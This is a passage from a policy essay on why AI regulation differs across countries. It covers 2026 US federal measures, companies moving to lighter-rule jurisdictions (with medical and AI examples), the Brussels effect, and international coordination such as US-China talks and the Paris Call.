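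By June the approach had changed. A new order asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The White House finished a voluntary framework for this testing in August.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Three serious bills were before Congress or in draft, and all would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. If they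 are right, the United States already has something like licensing for frontier models without a statute, and an index that scored only statutes would not capture it.

The bills' treatment of state laws has also changed. When its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, they promised uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, none of the three bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws.

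The December 2025 survey would therefore have been a good guide to the direction of American policy. Americans favoured safety over innovation and government over companies, and federal policy moved the same way on both questions. They had no clear preference between national and international rules, and the new measures are national.

Americans had wanted more safety rules for years while federal policy went the other way, so something else must explain why that policy changed direction in 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the change to April, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. For months before that, the administration had dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI.

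Mythos looks like a focusing event. It may have drawn voters' attention to a risk they already disliked, making it politically dangerous to ignore them just before the midterm elections, or it may have alarmed officials directly, whatever voters thought. The second explanation fits the details better. A government trying to please worried voters would want them to know what it was doing, but the White House had still not published its testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The measures also concentrate on catastrophic and security risks, though Americans worry about jobs as well. Public opinion probably still made it easier for the president to tighten the rules, because most voters wanted them tightened.

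Parts of the industry wanted rules too. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessments and tests that a model would have to pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). But later that month the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, appeared at the White House with AI executives and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). By early December there was still no federal law, despite an alarming event, a sympathetic public and a request from a leading company.

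### Developers, habits and rivalry

Governments may regulate AI lightly when developers are based in their country, to protect jobs, tax revenue and national prestige. This would explain US federal policy in 2025 well. It would also explain why France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023, during negotiations over the AI Act, that developers of the large models behind chatbots should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Italians were among the most worried about AI in Pew's survey two years later, so public opinion does not easily explain their government's position.

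But the location of developers doesn't predict AI rules reliably. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and it was the first state to pass a law on frontier AI. China has the largest AI industry outside the United States and checks chatbots before public launch. South Korea wants to become a leading AI power, and its AI law both supports the industry and imposes duties on companies. Industry seems to influence how strict the rules are more than whether they exist. Newsom's veto of the stronger California bill and South Korea's light fines fit that pattern.

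Regulatory habit better explains the form that rules take. The AI Act borrows heavily from EU law on the safety of products such as toys and lifts. It sorts systems by risk and makes companies show that the riskier ones meet technical standards before selling them. The EU kept this approach when it postponed its rules in 2026, as Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, points out in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. Habit can't explain why Britain, which kept much of the EU's product-safety law when it left, chose not to write a general AI law, or why the EU postponed its rules when it did.

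Public opinion doesn't explain the postponement well either. The share of Germans who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks was falling sharply while the EU was giving companies more time. Germany doesn't represent the whole EU, but if EU law had closely followed German opinion, it would have become stricter.

The last main alternative explanation is rivalry between the United States and China. A government that fears losing its lead has a reason to avoid rules that slow its own companies, and American opponents of regulation often made this argument in 2025. Rivalry may also influence public opinion. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the American and Chinese publics were the only two of the seven that did not favour international rules. If people in both countries want domestic control of AI because their governments are competing, opinion and policy would agree without either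 causing the other.

Yet the same rivalry can lead to stricter rules. Once a model can break into well-defended computer networks, a government has reasons to inspect it before rivals or criminals can use it. Rivalry is therefore of little use for forecasting unless one knows whether officials worry more about falling behind or about the models themselves. In the United States, their main worry seems to have changed within a few months of 2026, much faster than any survey has shown public attitudes to AI changing there.

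## How differing rules let companies choose where to work

Companies can avoid a strict law by locating an activity where the rules are lighter, which is called jurisdiction shopping. If moving is easy, a cautious public can get the law it wants and still fail to restrict the technology, because the work continues abroad. A government that expects companies to leave may also decide not to pass the law, which would weaken the link between public attitudes and regulation.

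### When moving pays

A company gains by moving when:

*compliance cost saved > cost of moving + value of markets lost*

The cost of moving includes new buildings, delays and the loss of employees who refuse to go. The value of lost markets is the profit from customers the company could no longer serve.

How much a company saves by moving depends on what triggers the rule. Some rules, such as licensing requirements for laboratories, apply to work done in a territory. Market-access rules apply to anyone who sells in a territory, wherever they made the product.

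A hypothetical company earns $30 million a year from customers in its home country, before compliance costs. A new rule would cost it $10 million a year, and moving its laboratory abroad would cost $15 million once. The table shows the results over five years, in millions of dollars and ignoring interest.

| Rule and response | Compliance cost saved | Cost of moving | Profit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
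| Rule on laboratory work: move the laboratory, keep selling at home | 50 | 15 | 0 | 35 |
| Market-access rule: move the laboratory, keep selling at home | 0 | 15 | 0 | −15 |
| Market-access rule: keep the laboratory, stop selling at home | 50 | 0 | 150 | −100 |

The company can escape the laboratory rule by moving, but the market-access rule still applies to everything it sells at home. To avoid that rule, it would have to give up its home customers, which would make financial sense only if they brought in less than $10 million a year. A country with a large market can therefore impose costly rules and keep its sellers, while one with a small market risks losing them.

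The new host may also change its rules. If there is a 50% chance that it will do so right after the move, the expected saving in the first row falls from $50 million to $25 million, which is still more than the cost of moving. If the chance is above 70%, moving costs more than it is expected to save.

### Mitochondrial replacement abroad

Medicine is a good test because many of its rules depend on where a procedure happens, and patients can travel, so a clinic that moves may keep most of its patients.

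In 2016 a team led by John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the first birth after mitochondrial replacement, to a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to mitochondrial disease. By its own account, the team worked on the eggs in New York and shipped a frozen embryo to Guadalajara, Mexico, for transfer to the mother. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017) quote this account in a correction in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*. Early reports had placed the procedure in Mexico, where a team member said there were "no rules".

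American law therefore still applied to the main part of the work. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* (Johnson and Bowman, 2022) reports that the FDA sent Zhang a letter in 2017 listing violations but named no specific sanctions and took no further action. Weak enforcement at home may have mattered as much as lighter rules abroad.

Chan, Palacios‐González and Medina Arellano (2017) write in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science* that Mexico did have relevant rules and that Zhang's team may have broken them. They worry that such "scientific tourism" will provoke the host country into stricter laws, which would hurt local scientists who can't afford to work elsewhere. Something similar had already happened in China, where the health ministry quickly prohibited a related technique as an infertility treatment after a team that included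 Zhang reported a pregnancy from it in 2003. Panama also tightened its rules on stem-cell treatments after clinics increasingly marketed unproven ones, according to *Unproven stem cell-based interventions marketed as treatments in Panama*.

Embryotools, a Spanish company, moved a whole trial to a clinic in Athens because Spanish law requires special approval for any fertility technique outside a list of four. The Greek regulator could approve the trial under existing law. The trial had 25 participants and had produced at least five births by October 2020. Johnson and Bowman report that the team planned to seek Spanish approval once it had results. The company could therefore avoid Spain's rules on trials without giving up the Spanish market.

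In Ukraine, a clinic working with Zhang charged local patients about $8,000 and foreigners $15,000. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of an investigation by *Nature*, reports that clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas now offer mitochondrial replacement to women who have trouble conceiving but no mitochondrial disease. There is little evidence that it helps them. One of the few published studies had 30 participants and no control group, and resulted in one birth.

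Regulation is only one reason patients travel abroad for fertility treatment. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine also lists access to care, cost, and privacy and cultural comfort, and says nobody has a precise count of these patients. The number of Americans choosing European fertility clinics grew by more than 37% in a year, mainly because of price, according to KFF Health News' *High Fertility Costs Push Americans Abroad for IVF Treatment*. Attributing all of this travel to strict laws would greatly exaggerate their effect.

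### Gene therapy in Próspera

Próspera is a privately run city on the Honduran island of Roatán, set up in 2017 under a law that let special zones write most of their own rules. Companies there can propose regulations for themselves, and the city's council has approved those proposed by a bank.

Minicircle, a company based in Austin, Texas, set up a clinical site in Próspera in 2021. Its gene therapy makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth, and is not meant to affect the patient's future children. Medical tourists had received it on the island by late 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical Tourists Go to Honduras for a Supposed Fountain of Youth* (2023). One gene therapy treatment at a Próspera clinic reportedly cost around $25,000, according to the political science site Good Authority.

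A second company, Unlimited Bio, told the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology that it brought a gene therapy to market in Próspera within six months of incorporating there. Its chief executive, Ivan Morgunov, doubts that American or European regulators would approve such treatments based on data from Próspera. The company therefore gives up much larger markets, at least for now, and relies on patients who come to it, most of whom live outside Honduras. This can work for an expensive treatment with a few hundred wealthy customers, but much less well for a drug that millions of people need.

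Próspera also shows how uncertain a haven can be. Honduras repealed the law behind the zones, and its Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in September 2024 (Reuters, *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional*, 2024). Próspera's developer had brought a treaty claim against Honduras for as much as $10.7 billion, which it cut to $1.6 billion in January 2026 (Simson, *US Property Developer Now Seeking $1.6B From Honduras*, 2026). In March 2026, under a new president, Honduras signed up again to the international arbitration convention it had left in 2024 (IISD, *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims*, 2026). Even so, Próspera's own newsletter announced that month that a Miami company, Klothea Bio, had begun a clinical study there.

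In a complaint filed in Delaware in August 2026, Minicircle (2026) says it went abroad because trials in the United States cost too much for a start-up. It alleges that the city's promoter falsely promised strict enforcement of the city's rules, including regular audits of financial firms, and that Minicircle suffered losses after depositing money in a local bank. These are one side's claims, but they suggest that a company that wants light rules for its own product may still want strict rules for its bank.

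### Embryo editing: plans without pregnancies

Most countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so a company that wants to do it has a reason to look for a country that allows it. Several American start-ups have looked, but none is known to have gone ahead.

*Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company, was searching for places that allow embryo editing. The company has $30 million in funding from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In a KQED radio interview, *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, Long named the United Arab Emirates as a possibility but said she and her colleagues could not find out how the arrangement would work. Company executives had privately said they had identified an interested couple. Preventive's founder called that inaccurate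 and said there would be no baby until research showed the technique was safe.

Bootstrap Bio had vaguer plans for Honduras. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* cites a Bloomberg report that the company might start pregnancies there in 2026 or 2027. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that the company's co-founder spoke instead of possible trials of gene editing in adults in Próspera. The company started neither the pregnancies nor the trials. It ran out of money in late 2025, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*.

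Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, closed after a dispute between its founders that involved a separate entity in the Cayman Islands. One founder, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which says it will operate only in the United States. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that by September 2026 the company was arguing that it might be time to reconsider the American ban. Changing American law would open a far larger market than a clinic in a small foreign zone.

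Moving abroad would not remove every obstacle. Investors can still refuse to fund the work, as Bootstrap Bio discovered. The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the newest editing tools, forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes, and that contract would still bind a company abroad. Above all, nobody has shown that the procedure is safe.

### Where an AI company is located

An AI company can spread its activities across different places much more than a clinic, which has to treat patients somewhere. OpenAI is registered in Delaware, has its headquarters in San Francisco, uses a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, and sells to customers around the world. Saying that such a company has "left" a country could mean that it moved its registration, its headquarters or its computing elsewhere, or that it stopped selling there.

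| What moves | How hard it is to move | Rules it might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Easy | Company law, some taxes |
| Training | Moderately hard; needs chips and power | Rules on copying data, building and energy use |
| Staff | Hard; many would refuse | Employment law, rules on research |
| Sales | Easy to stop, but costs revenue | Market-access rules |

Registering in another country does little to help a company avoid AI laws, because few of them depend on where a company is registered. The EU's AI Act applies to developers that put a model on the European market, regardless of where they are based or where they trained the model.

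Rules on training are easier to escape, because a developer can train its model in another country. British copyright law, for example, covers copying done in Britain. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped that part of the case in 2025 for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Stability AI may not have been trying to avoid British law, since much of the world's computing capacity is in the United States.

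Data centres sometimes move because of local rules. Singapore largely stopped approving new ones between 2019 and 2022 because they used so much power and land. Many operators built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, instead. They lost little by moving because they could still serve customers in Singapore.

The Gulf's new data centres are a weaker example of companies choosing a location for its rules. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Neither the United States nor the United Arab Emirates then had a general AI law, so the companies had few AI rules to escape. The Emirates offered energy and money. The project also depended on American chips, which the US government could stop Nvidia from exporting, so building there did not free the companies from American control.

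Companies that threaten to leave usually talk about moving their staff or headquarters, although staff are the hardest to move. In 2024 OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that moving the headquarters would not help because the bill would cover any company doing business in California, as a market-access rule does. A year later California passed a lighter law on frontier AI, and the leading developers stayed.

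Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Press reports linked the move to American limits on investment in Chinese AI and to the difficulty of getting American technology in China. Regulation was therefore probably a reason for the move, but the rules concerned investment and trade, not AI safety. Manus was still subject to Chinese scrutiny after it moved. When Meta agreed to buy the company, Chinese officials began reviewing in January 2026 whether the deal complied with China's export rules.

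### Products withheld from Europe

In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. Companies have delayed products more often than they have left the market.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
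| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | September 2024 | Licence excluded developers based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation, according to Meta |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models only took effect in August 2025, so they did not directly cause any of these delays. Meta may have had the Act partly in mind, but its dispute with European regulators at the time was mostly about using people's posts as training data. It would therefore be a mistake to blame AI regulation for every delayed product.

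The delays also fit the inequality, because waiting five months costs a company far less than giving up one of the world's richest markets. Waiting also gives lawyers time to work out what the rules require, and it can put pressure on regulators because customers notice what they are missing. Apple, for instance, publicly blamed EU competition law for its delay.

Meta's response to European regulation gave other companies a reason to locate outside the EU. Its licence barred companies based in the EU from building on the image-reading models, but it let Europeans use products that contained them. An American start-up could build an app with the model and sell it in Paris, while a French start-up could not build the same app.

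In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but it stayed in the European market and remained subject to the Act.

Open-weight models are much harder to control. Their developers publish the files needed to run them, and anyone can copy those files. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download DeepSeek's model files and run them on their own computers. A market-access rule puts little pressure on a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in the country. Regulators can still act against local companies that host the model or build products on it, but not easily against someone who runs it at home.

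### The Brussels effect

A strict market-access rule can also affect people far outside the territory where it applies. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's version of this the Brussels effect, in her 2020 book of the same name. A company that must meet European standards to sell in Europe may decide it is cheaper to meet them everywhere. If so, European attitudes toward a technology could influence products in countries where people have not asked for stricter rules.

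Bradford gives five conditions for this to happen. The market must be large, its regulators must be capable, and its rules must be strict. The rules must also concern something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, companies must find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version of their product for other markets.

Software often doesn't meet the last condition. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft and Facebook both had to comply in Europe. Microsoft chose to extend the law's main privacy rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe, whose contracts had been with its Irish company, would no longer fall under the law.

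Whether an AI company applies a European rule worldwide depends on which part of the product the rule affects. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer would rather not train a second one for Europe, so rules about training data or safety tests are likely to affect the model that everyone uses. A developer can much more easily add a label, remove a feature or block a use in Europe alone. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung reached a similar conclusion in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written before the EU adopted the AI Act. They expected parts of the EU's rules to spread, particularly through large American companies selling high-risk systems.

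There is still little direct evidence that the forecast was right. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google apply their safety frameworks to models they sell worldwide, and the EU's code asks for such a framework. But all three companies had published one before the code existed, so the EU can't be the only reason the frameworks exist, though it may have made them harder to abandon. Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident in their forecast for the Act's high-risk rules, which have been delayed and so have had little chance to change products.

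### Does strict regulation drive companies away?

Economists have studied a similar question about pollution for decades. If strict environmental rules drove factories abroad, polluting industries would gather in countries with weak rules. Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the American evidence in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (1995) and found little sign of a large effect. Compliance was a small share of most companies' costs, and differences in wages, materials and transport mattered more.

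*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), by Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor, found a clearer effect than earlier studies had, using data on American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Imports grew most in industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, regulation accounted for about a tenth of the growth in trade. Earlier studies may have missed this partly because heavily polluting industries, such as cement, are often the hardest to move.

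Competition can also make rules stricter. In *Trading Up* (1995), Vogel described how California's tough limits on car emissions spread, because manufacturers wanted to sell in such a large market and other states could adopt the same standard. A company could escape pollution rules for factories by moving its factory, but a carmaker had to meet California's limits wherever it built its cars, unless it gave up Californian customers.

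Nobody appears to have measured how much of the movement of AI work is due to regulation. A rough calculation suggests that the share due to AI laws is small for data centres. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs around $50 billion, including its chips. If a developer employed 200 people to comply with AI laws, at $500,000 each a year, it would spend $500 million over five years, or 1% of the cost of the data centre. A site that is slightly cheaper to build on, or that gets electricity a few months sooner, could easily be worth more than avoiding every AI law.

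Other kinds of regulation may matter much more. A data centre needs planning permission, a grid connection and sometimes permits for its own gas turbines. Export controls determine which countries can buy the best chips. The calculation also leaves out delay. If a government made a developer wait three months before releasing a model, the lost sales could far exceed the cost of 200 employees. But the delay would apply to any developer selling in that country, regardless of where it trained the model.

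Companies also stay where they are because investors and experienced researchers are concentrated in a few places, especially around San Francisco, and a start-up that leaves may struggle to replace them. Some regulation even helps these places. California has long refused to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this helped Silicon Valley grow by letting skilled people move between companies.

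### When governments fear departures

A threat to leave can change a law even if the company would never carry it out. Officials don't know what moving would cost, and companies have a reason to make it sound easy.

Delaware is the clearest example of a government loosening its rules to keep companies. It earns a large share of its revenue from businesses that register there. After a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024, Tesla's shareholders voted to move its registration to Texas, and other companies considered leaving too. In March 2025 Delaware changed its law to make it harder for shareholders to sue over deals involving directors and controlling owners. The threat to leave was credible because changing a registration is cheap and doesn't require a company to give up customers.

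Governments' fear that companies will leave is harder to identify in AI policy. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main stated objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. The EU's official reason for postponing its high-risk rules was that technical standards were unfinished, but dozens of European companies had also asked for a pause, and the American government had been criticising EU technology rules. Most of the companies were worried about falling behind foreign rivals, which is different from a government worrying that companies will leave, although both concerns lead to looser rules.

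Britain's debate over copyright shows that fear of losing AI work to other countries doesn't always decide policy. In December 2024 the government proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner objected, partly because it believed that unclear law was leading developers to train models abroad. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against the plan. In the consultation's online survey, 3% of respondents supported it and 88% wanted developers to get a licence in every case, though the respondents were not typical of the public. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option, even though developers could still avoid British copyright law by training elsewhere.

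## What this means for coordinating rules on frontier AI

Countries usually don't need the same rules when any harm stays inside the country whose rules allowed it. If one country lets employers use a biased hiring program, most of the applicants the program treats unfairly live there, and voters can demand a change. But a model that helps someone make a dangerous virus or break into a foreign bank can harm people in countries with much stricter rules.

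### The least careful country

When an AI system can cause harm across borders, everyone's safety depends heavily on the least careful country able to build it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a similar problem in 1983, using an imaginary island where each landowner builds part of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest part, so raising any other part doesn't keep anyone dry.

Suppose four countries can build dangerous AI systems. In A, B and C, strict rules keep the chance that a local developer causes an international disaster within ten years down to 1%. In D the chance is 10%. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the four risks as independent. The chance of at least one disaster is:

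*1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90) = 12.7%*

| Change | Risk in A, B and C (each) | Risk in D | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 12.7% |
| A, B and C halve their risk | 0.5% | 10% | 11.3% |
| D halves its risk | 1% | 5% | 7.8% |
| A, B and C halve their risk, but some developers move to D | 0.5% | 12% | 13.3% |

D can reduce the danger far more by halving its risk than the other three can by halving theirs. In the last row, stricter rules in A, B and C make everyone less safe. This could happen only if developers benefited from moving to D.

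Now suppose only C and D have developers that can build such systems. The chance of a disaster is 10.9%, and A and B can't change it by passing stricter rules because they have no such developers to regulate. If D becomes as careful as C, the chance falls to 2.0%.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that the capacity to weaponise AI was concentrated in two countries and a few companies (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The opinions that matter most are therefore those of Americans and Chinese, the only two publics in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment that did not favour international rules. Cautious publics elsewhere can influence the rules only through diplomacy or their power as customers.

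The argument has limits. A country's safety doesn't depend only on what developers do abroad, because the country can also protect itself by securing its computer networks or preparing to make vaccines quickly. More countries may also become able to build dangerous systems, and an agreement between two of them would then cover less of the risk. Still, the argument explains why a careful country gains little by acting alone. Guterres similarly warned that isolated, unverifiable pauses in AI development would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

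### What earlier agreements required

Countries with opposite views of nuclear power have shared rules against the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they don't divert nuclear material to make bombs. Each country still decides whether to have nuclear power plants. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open their country's only plant, and South Korea has built more than twenty reactors, but both countries accept inspections.

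For the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments had to agree on only two things: that more countries with the bomb would be dangerous, and what inspectors should measure. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, for example, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Even so, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq joined but hid a weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

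Peaceful and dangerous uses are harder to separate for AI than for nuclear technology. Ordinary reactor fuel needs further processing before it can go into a bomb, and inspectors can look for that processing. But the same AI model can help either a bank or a thief find a flaw in the bank's software.

The Cartagena Protocol, which governments adopted in 2000, handled disagreement over GM crops by letting importing countries refuse them. An exporter has to notify the importing country before the first shipment of GM seed for planting and wait for its consent. The importing country can refuse even if the scientific evidence of harm is uncertain. Grain for food or animal feed faces lighter rules. More than 170 countries joined without having to agree on whether GM crops were safe.

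The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, all major crop exporters, stayed out of the Cartagena Protocol, the treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms. Their absence did less damage than one might expect, because an importing country can stop a shipment at the port regardless of who sent it. But in the late 1990s, farmers in southern Brazil planted GM soybeans smuggled from Argentina, and in 2003 the Brazilian government gave in and legalised the sale of the harvest. Border controls would be less effective against open-weight AI models, because their files are much easier to smuggle than soybeans.

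A moratorium on heritable genome editing would have required more of countries, because all of them would have had to follow the same rule for a time. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* (2022) describes a 2019 call by 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries for a global moratorium on clinical use. Governments would pledge to allow no edited pregnancies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. A country could later set its own rules after giving notice and consulting others. Governments never made such an agreement, even though most countries with a policy already banned the practice.

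*Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) explains why a moratorium is harder to agree on than it seems. Governments would have to decide exactly what it would prohibit, how long it would last and what would end it. Researchers could also move to countries with laxer rules.

Kaan and colleagues also point to the UN's attempt to restrict human cloning. Hardly any government defended cloning babies, but some insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research. Negotiators gave up on a treaty, and in 2005 the General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Many of the countries that voted against it had scientists whose research it would have affected.

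| Agreement | What countries had to agree on | What they could decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear weapons should not spread, and inspectors may check nuclear material | Whether to use nuclear power |
| Cartagena Protocol | Importing countries may refuse GM seed | Whether GM crops are acceptable |
| Proposed editing moratorium | No edited pregnancies for a fixed period | Laboratory research, and what to allow afterwards |

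Countries seem to have agreed more easily when they could leave their moral differences unresolved. Nearly all of them opposed the birth of cloned babies, but the cloning talks failed because they disagreed about cloning for research. By the same logic, an AI agreement limited to international disasters would have a better chance than one that also covered copyright, hiring or what chatbots may say.

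### What publics would accept

Countries that coordinate their rules often have to rely on one another's regulators. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively.

| Regulator | Median who trust it | Median who don't |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

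The EU's lead comes partly from people in other countries, a median of 48% of whom trusted it to regulate AI. But in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, about a third or fewer did. Among Americans, 43% trusted the EU, almost as many as trusted their own country, while 13% trusted China. Pew did not survey people in China, so it has no figure for their trust in American regulators.

People may have been judging the foreign power in general more than its AI rules. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. A trade dispute or a war could therefore reduce public trust in another country's safety tests even if the tests stayed the same.

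*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance* (Gallego, Kuo and Raviv) reports a mid-2024 survey of 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China about what kind of international agreement on AI they want. In a conjoint experiment, respondents compared proposed agreements that differed in the number of member countries (40 to 160), who led the drafting, how strongly the agreement would be enforced, and which problem it addressed.

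Respondents cared most about broad membership. They also preferred UN leadership and some enforcement over none. Proposals to protect personal data attracted the most support, although respondents more often named autonomous weapons and job losses as their main worries. An agreement designed to be popular might therefore do little about catastrophic risks.

The experiment varied how many countries took part but not which ones. A treaty with 160 members would count as broad even without the United States and China, though it would then cover few of the most important developers. Respondents might also feel differently about enforcement if it meant foreign inspectors in their own country's data centres.

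Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the US and China, about six military uses of AI. Lethal force without human control had the least support in every country, so Americans and Chinese agree on at least that point. But people who saw more risk in AI tended to be more supportive of military AI overall. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see it as a strategic necessity. If so, greater fear of AI could make people want their own military to have more of it.

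### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China have started to talk but agreed on little. At a September summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term both governments now use for AI. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

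Such a channel has a precedent in nuclear power. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. They could agree quickly because countries for and against nuclear power both wanted to be warned.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that AI needed minimum guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement matches public opinion in both countries, though there is no sign that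 opinion produced it.

*‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that at the September summit Xi urged safeguards to keep civilian AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. The answers Lundgren and Tallberg got from the Chinese and American publics would suggest the opposite.

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a different group for the signing of the Paris Call, a declaration on frontier AI. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the original signatories, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

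The developers that signed the declaration promised to disclose their models' known risks and to make sure they could shut the models down, even during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories plan to develop common evaluation methods and share information about serious incidents. They set no common limit on how much risk is acceptable, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was weak. It could still matter if governments write its promises into law.

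The UN includes far more countries. In 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Guterres said 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on AI before.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to support it.

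The US government is likely to be the hardest to persuade. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That month Trump brought together leading executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

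### Ways to coordinate

#### A shared minimum

Governments could agree on a few basic safety rules and let each country add stricter ones. Guterres told the Security Council in November that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The guardrails Trump and Xi discussed could become a very modest version of this. Publics would have to agree only on the minimum, and rules on weapons that kill without human control could be one place to start because publics in different countries dislike them.

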